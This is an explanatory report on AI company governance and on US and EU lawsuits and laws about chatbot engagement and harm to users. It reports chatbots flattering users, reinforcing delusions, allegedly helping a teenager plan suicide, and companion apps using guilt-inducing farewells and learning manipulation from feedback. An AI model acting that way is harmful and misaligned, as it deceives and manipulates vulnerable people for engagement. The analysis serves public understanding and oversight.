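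The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of those seats needs a further approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it gave its seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of that vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, hold shares that generally have no vote.

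If Anthropic proposed the same evening message for Claude, the trustees could try to stop it only through the directors they elect. The trustees have a right to advance notice of some major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Sending users an evening message resembles neither of these. Published descriptions of the trust don't mention any power like the OpenAI committee's right to halt a release.

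It is also unclear how far the trustees could go before someone overruled them. In May 2026 the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argued that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, a power Fried called a kill switch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The listing may have changed the rule, since Fried and Reiter wrote before the new share classes existed. On either reading, stockholders can remove a check that trustees with no Anthropic stock were supposed to provide.

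### Founder control at Meta and Google

Meta has no comparable trust or charitable parent. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, according to the investor site Webull, so he can choose the board and overrule every other shareholder. He is therefore freer than most executives to give up revenue for safety. He could have approved the parental control that Meta's staff wanted in 2024, however much revenue it lost, and no investor could have removed him for it.

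Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose charter names no public benefit for directors to balance against profit. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but keep shares with extra votes. Alphabet's directors can still reject an engaging feature, because courts usually accept a board's judgement that something would damage the business in the long run. They would have to justify the decision by its benefit to the company, whereas OpenAI's directors could justify it by its benefit to humanity.

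### What a share listing changes

Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman said in September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad moment to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It had also cut its private fundraising target in the meantime from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected.

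Listed American companies normally report revenue and profit every quarter. They don't have to report how many people use their products, but companies that depend on a large audience often do, and investors then notice any slowdown. Anthropic faced similar scrutiny of its growth even before it listed. Its third-quarter revenue grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth". The company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. A manager at OpenAI who wanted to drop the evening message would have to give up a 5% rise in daily use that investors might see.

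Anthropic's founders don't need to fear losing a shareholder vote. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public prospectus, warns buyers that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. But Anthropic still has to keep growing to meet its spending commitments. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September.

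Listing also forces companies to disclose more. They generally have to explain how they set their top executives' bonuses, so OpenAI would have to reveal whether user growth raises its leaders' pay. They must also warn investors about serious risks, which may include lawsuits over harm to users. The Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose only to its stockholders, and only every two years, unless the company's own rules require more. OpenAI promised California a public report every year, with the first due in late October 2026.

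Misleading statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If it repeated this in a prospectus and internal records later showed that it did, shareholders could sue over any resulting fall in the share price. The threat of a suit would give OpenAI a financial reason to keep its promise. But such a suit compensates investors, not users, and a company could avoid the risk by making vaguer promises.

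Employees' shares can add to the pressure to grow or help staff resist it. After a listing, staff can see every day what their stock is worth, and someone who delays a popular feature may be reducing their own savings and their colleagues'. But people who can sell their shares can afford to resign and criticise the company. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which weakens their motive to maximise its price but doesn't change the incentives of thousands of employees.

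### The case for mission guardians

OpenAI's restructuring is good evidence that a charitable mission can limit a company. Two public officials had the legal power to object to the original plan, and OpenAI made concessions. The critics at Not For Private Gain think the public still lost a great deal, but they regard the rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission as the most important concession. Officials would have had no similar power over Meta, because it never had a non-profit to protect.

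Guardians can also have influence without using their powers. A manager who expects Kolter's committee to ask about emotional reliance may test for it beforehand, or drop a feature that would fail. This would leave no public record, so critics who count only vetoes will underestimate the committee's influence. Directors also don't need to examine every notification. The committee could set a limit on how much any launch may increase reliance, leave staff to apply it, and review only the exceptions.

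### The case that they can't govern ordinary products

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter argue that people with the power to override investors may damage both the company and their own cause. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave that company the rights permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

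Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had full legal authority but little practical power once the staff refused to work for it. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen made a related objection, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's account of two formal delays is some evidence against Weissman's claim.

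Ordinary product decisions rarely lead to dramatic confrontations like these. Suppose OpenAI makes twenty small changes in a year and each raises emotional reliance by 2%. No single change would seem worth a director's time, but together they would raise reliance by almost half (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). Part-time directors who depend on the company for information would struggle to notice this, and a limit on the increase from each launch wouldn't catch it.

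OpenAI could measure the combined effect of the year's changes by keeping a small group of users on a version without any of them and comparing that group with everyone else. The committee's power to require "mitigation measures" may let it demand this comparison, if OpenAI accepts that emotional dependence is a safety issue.

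## What do courts and laws now require?

Unlike a safety committee, which can act only on what a company tells it, a court can order the company to hand over its internal records. Plaintiffs in American chatbot lawsuits mostly argue that the product was defectively designed, that the company deceived people about the product's safety, or both. Neither theory makes it illegal to build a product that people use a lot.

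### Defective design and deception

Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman uses both theories. Under the tests in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida also argues that OpenAI could have reduced the harm with a reasonable alternative design. Liability is strict, so a careful company can still lose, but the plaintiff has to show that the defect caused an injury.

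A plaintiff using this theory has to identify a feature, such as a tendency to agree, and show that it made the product dangerous. They don't have to prove that OpenAI wanted people to talk for longer, but evidence about engagement still helps. Suppose a company's tests showed that a less agreeable version worked equally well but lost 2% of daily users. The plaintiff could then point to both a safer design and a likely reason the company rejected it.

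Under Florida's consumer protection law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer and leave them worse off. The state can seek penalties for the deception without showing that it caused a particular death. But it has to show that what the company told people about its product differed from the truth.

OpenAI's statement in an August 2025 post that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" is an obvious one to check against the company's conduct. Nick Turley's target of 5% more daily users doesn't plainly contradict it, because OpenAI also said in the post that it tracks return visits. Records showing that staff had rewarded a model for longer conversations would be much more damaging.

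### Raine and the other private cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, with claims including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT helped their 16-year-old son plan his suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see the signs. Their complaint and Florida's both quote a message in which the chatbot offered his conversation with it as "the first place where someone actually sees you". In October 2025 the parents also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide to increase engagement.

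OpenAI responded in November that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages support OpenAI's case that it had safeguards, but they also show that its software repeatedly detected his distress, yet the conversations continued.

OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits by October 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

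Allan Brooks's case involves money most directly. According to the Florida Attorney General, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the idea. He bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. One sale doesn't show that OpenAI trained its model to sell subscriptions this way, but the company could search its records for similar conversations.

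### Speech, immunity and causation

An early test of these defences came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, wrote that she was not prepared to treat those words as speech at that stage. She let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury. Other judges may follow Conway's ruling but don't have to.

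Design is harder to separate from speech in a chatbot than in most products. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a flattering reply is both a result of how the company trained the model and a string of words. OpenAI can argue that penalising agreeableness means penalising what ChatGPT says. A plaintiff can answer that the suit is about the reward signal used in training, which is not an expression of opinion.

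Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. A companion app might have a better argument for immunity when another user wrote the character. Even social networks can't always use the immunity against claims about a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's maker after a fatal car crash, over a filter that displayed a user's speed.

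Causation may be the most effective defence. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In suicide cases, a defendant can point out that the person was already in crisis. Transcripts show what a chatbot said before a death, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. The randomised trials of chatbots don't show this either, since none was large enough to measure an effect on suicide. Conway found Garcia's account of causation plausible enough for the case to continue, but a jury would apply a much higher standard.

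### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, because longer conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive plans. According to the complaint, OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked into conversations by any means".

Parts of this allegation go further than the public evidence. Florida says OpenAI introduced sycophancy in 2025 as a feature to manipulate people. OpenAI says it was a mistake in an update, and no published record shows a decision to flatter users. Florida also cites the MIT trial's finding that heavier users were lonelier, but this is only a correlation. The allegation also leaves out the cost of computing, which offsets part of any gain from longer conversations.

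In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. The order would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

### The eight suits of October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI earned people's trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

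The states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer protection law. Nebraska's attorney general also wanted Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Kansas's attorney general said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, which had more than 150 AI bills but had not held committee votes on most of them.

Arkansas wants a fine of $10,000 for each violation, doubled if the victim was elderly or had a disability, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. At the basic rate, OpenAI could owe $1 billion if the court counts each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, but at most $100,000 if it counts ten misleading advertisements instead.

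The states also want changes to ChatGPT, but some of their boldest requests concern other dangers. Arkansas asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows they will follow human values. Neither order would affect how much weight OpenAI gives to users' ratings or whether ChatGPT sends them notifications.

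### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it protects young people better than many other AI products do, and that states should write rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. It estimates users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain, according to a statement quoted by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. It also offers tools for parents and does not allow advertising aimed at children, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards for conversations about suicide and sex.

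Common Sense Media said in October that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before the August release. A court could therefore find that OpenAI misled people in the past and still see little reason to order a redesign.

OpenAI also published two figures on teenagers' use, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are evidence that most teenagers aren't hooked, but a minority could still be heavy users. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 5% spent 100, the average would be 14.5 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may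 also confide in it at night. OpenAI could answer its critics better by publishing how much time its heaviest teenage users spend on ChatGPT and what they use it for.

### What the states borrowed from social media

State attorneys general had already brought this kind of case against social media companies. Iowa sued TikTok in January 2024 for misleading parents about what children could see (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Bird Sues TikTok for Misleading Parents*, 2024). Arkansas sued Google over YouTube's allegedly addictive design (Arkansas Attorney General, *Attorney General Griffin Announces Lawsuit Against Google, YouTube, and Parent Company Alphabet*), using the same deceptive practices law that it now uses against OpenAI. These suits focus on what the companies built and promised, so they are harder to dismiss as complaints about what other people posted.

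Plaintiffs using this approach have also started to win. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the verdict implies at least 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms.

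Meta also settled with nearly every state in August, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. It could pay up to $18 billion, and it agreed to add stronger child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the New Mexico total is less than two days of revenue and the settlement is at most about a month's. The settlement doesn't bind any other company, although Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

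The states' record against Meta does not guarantee success against OpenAI. States had spent years collecting Meta's internal research, while much of the evidence against OpenAI so far consists of transcripts, advertisements and press reports. That may change, because in June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. The subpoena covers user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal blog theinnovationattorney, puts the number of states at 42 and includes sycophancy among the subjects. The public may not see what OpenAI hands over unless it becomes evidence in a case.

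### Laws on companions and manipulation

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, but some newer rules ban certain practices in advance or require companies to explain their methods.

| Rule | Scope | Main duty | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Publish a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
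| New York's companion law | AI that simulates a sustained relationship | Refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services; remind everyone every three hours that they are not talking to a human | State attorney general, with penalties up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | Prevent manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Attorney general and private plaintiffs | Passed in 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
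| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions | Explain how they make money from engagement and test for harm | FTC, the US consumer protection agency | Orders issued in September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems offered or used in the EU | Avoid manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Mostly national authorities, with fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since February 2025 |

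California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant like ChatGPT can hold a personal conversation over many sessions, so it may well count as a companion. New York's definition is similar and mentions systems that remember earlier conversations and ask unprompted questions about feelings.

The three-hour reminders will reach very few people. In the MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. Requiring reminders also doesn't restrict the rest of the product, so a company can comply while training its model to make each session longer.

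An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, and to undergo regular outside audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that might put validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, or engagement ahead of its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on such products for minors.

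Washington's law comes closest to regulating engagement itself. It bans techniques such as prompting a minor to come back for companionship, praising them excessively to prolong use, and acting lonely or hurt when they want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found chatbots acting lonely or hurt in their audit of companion apps, so a regulator could test for this by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times. The law doesn't protect adults from these techniques. It may also miss the most effective response to a goodbye in their experiment, which was to hint at something interesting to come, because this involves neither praise nor distress.

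The European ban covers adults too, and a company can break it without intending any harm. The European Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system may learn to manipulate people because it can exploit human feedback during training, as Williams and colleagues saw in their simulated therapy chatbot. But the ban applies only if a technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Evidence of a suicide or a large financial loss could meet this standard, but a slight rise in loneliness across a hundred million users probably would not, because a regulator would struggle to show that any one person's decision had caused significant harm. A separate part of the ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and may be easier to apply to products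 for lonely teenagers.

The FTC asked Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they monetise engagement, develop characters, and monitor effects on children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be very informative, but such studies are slow. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that senators introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors, and that 36 attorneys general asked Congress in November not to block states from regulating AI.

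### What frontier safety laws leave out

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most capable models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. RAISE takes effect in January 2027 and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve, for example, a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover the harm from a chatbot that makes ten million people slightly more dependent on it, because that harm does not occur in a single incident.

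Neither law would normally require a company to disclose that it had doubled the weight of users' ratings in training, set its staff a target of 5% more daily users, or launched whichever version won an A/B test on return visits. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, so an engineer worried only about the new weight on ratings could not rely on that protection. The companion laws don't require these disclosures either. From July 2027 California will require companion companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but that number can rise because more users are in distress or because the software detects distress better.

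### Would disclosure or audits help?

A disclosure law could require a large chatbot company to state each year whether users' ratings or behaviour affect its models' rewards, what usage targets its product teams have, and which results decide its A/B tests. The company could also have to report how the year's changes affected users' emotional reliance on its chatbot. Investigators and parents could then learn what the company was aiming for without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. An annual report would come too late for a sudden failure like the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, so a company would also need to report major changes when it made them.

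Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the exact weights in a reward, or the data behind it, secret, because these details could help a competitor copy an expensive model. The case is much weaker for the general kinds of signal they use, and OpenAI has already disclosed that it uses thumbs-up ratings and tracks return visits. A law could make companies publish the kinds of signal they use and show the exact weights only to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

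A company might also argue that a disclosure law forces it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to disclose a usage target should be easier to defend because the target is a plain fact about the business. A company would probably still challenge it.

Audits can check whether a company's statements are true, but they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $500,000 audit would take 0.001% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, and 1% of the $50 million that Character.AI expected to reach at the end of 2025. Exempting small companies could leave out apps such as PolyBuzz and Talkie, which are much smaller than ChatGPT and used manipulative farewells in more than half of the test conversations. A cheaper audit for such apps might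 consist of a few hundred scripted conversations and a short list of questions about notifications and training. Auditors would also need to be independent of the companies that pay them, since a company could otherwise choose the firm that asked the easiest questions.

A rule against "optimising for engagement" would have to define the term, and a company could work around a narrow definition. In Chai Research's trial, rewarding replies that users didn't ask to replace brought more people back than rewarding longer conversations, so a ban on rewarding length would have missed the more effective method. But a ban on anything that raises retention would also ban bug fixes and more accurate answers.

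Lawmakers can avoid much of the difficulty of defining engagement by banning specific conduct, such as farewells that make users feel guilty for leaving, and requiring evidence about everything else. For example, a company could still choose between versions of a product by how often users return if it also measured emotional reliance and gave an auditor both results. The auditor would only have to decide whether the company had launched a version that made people more dependent.
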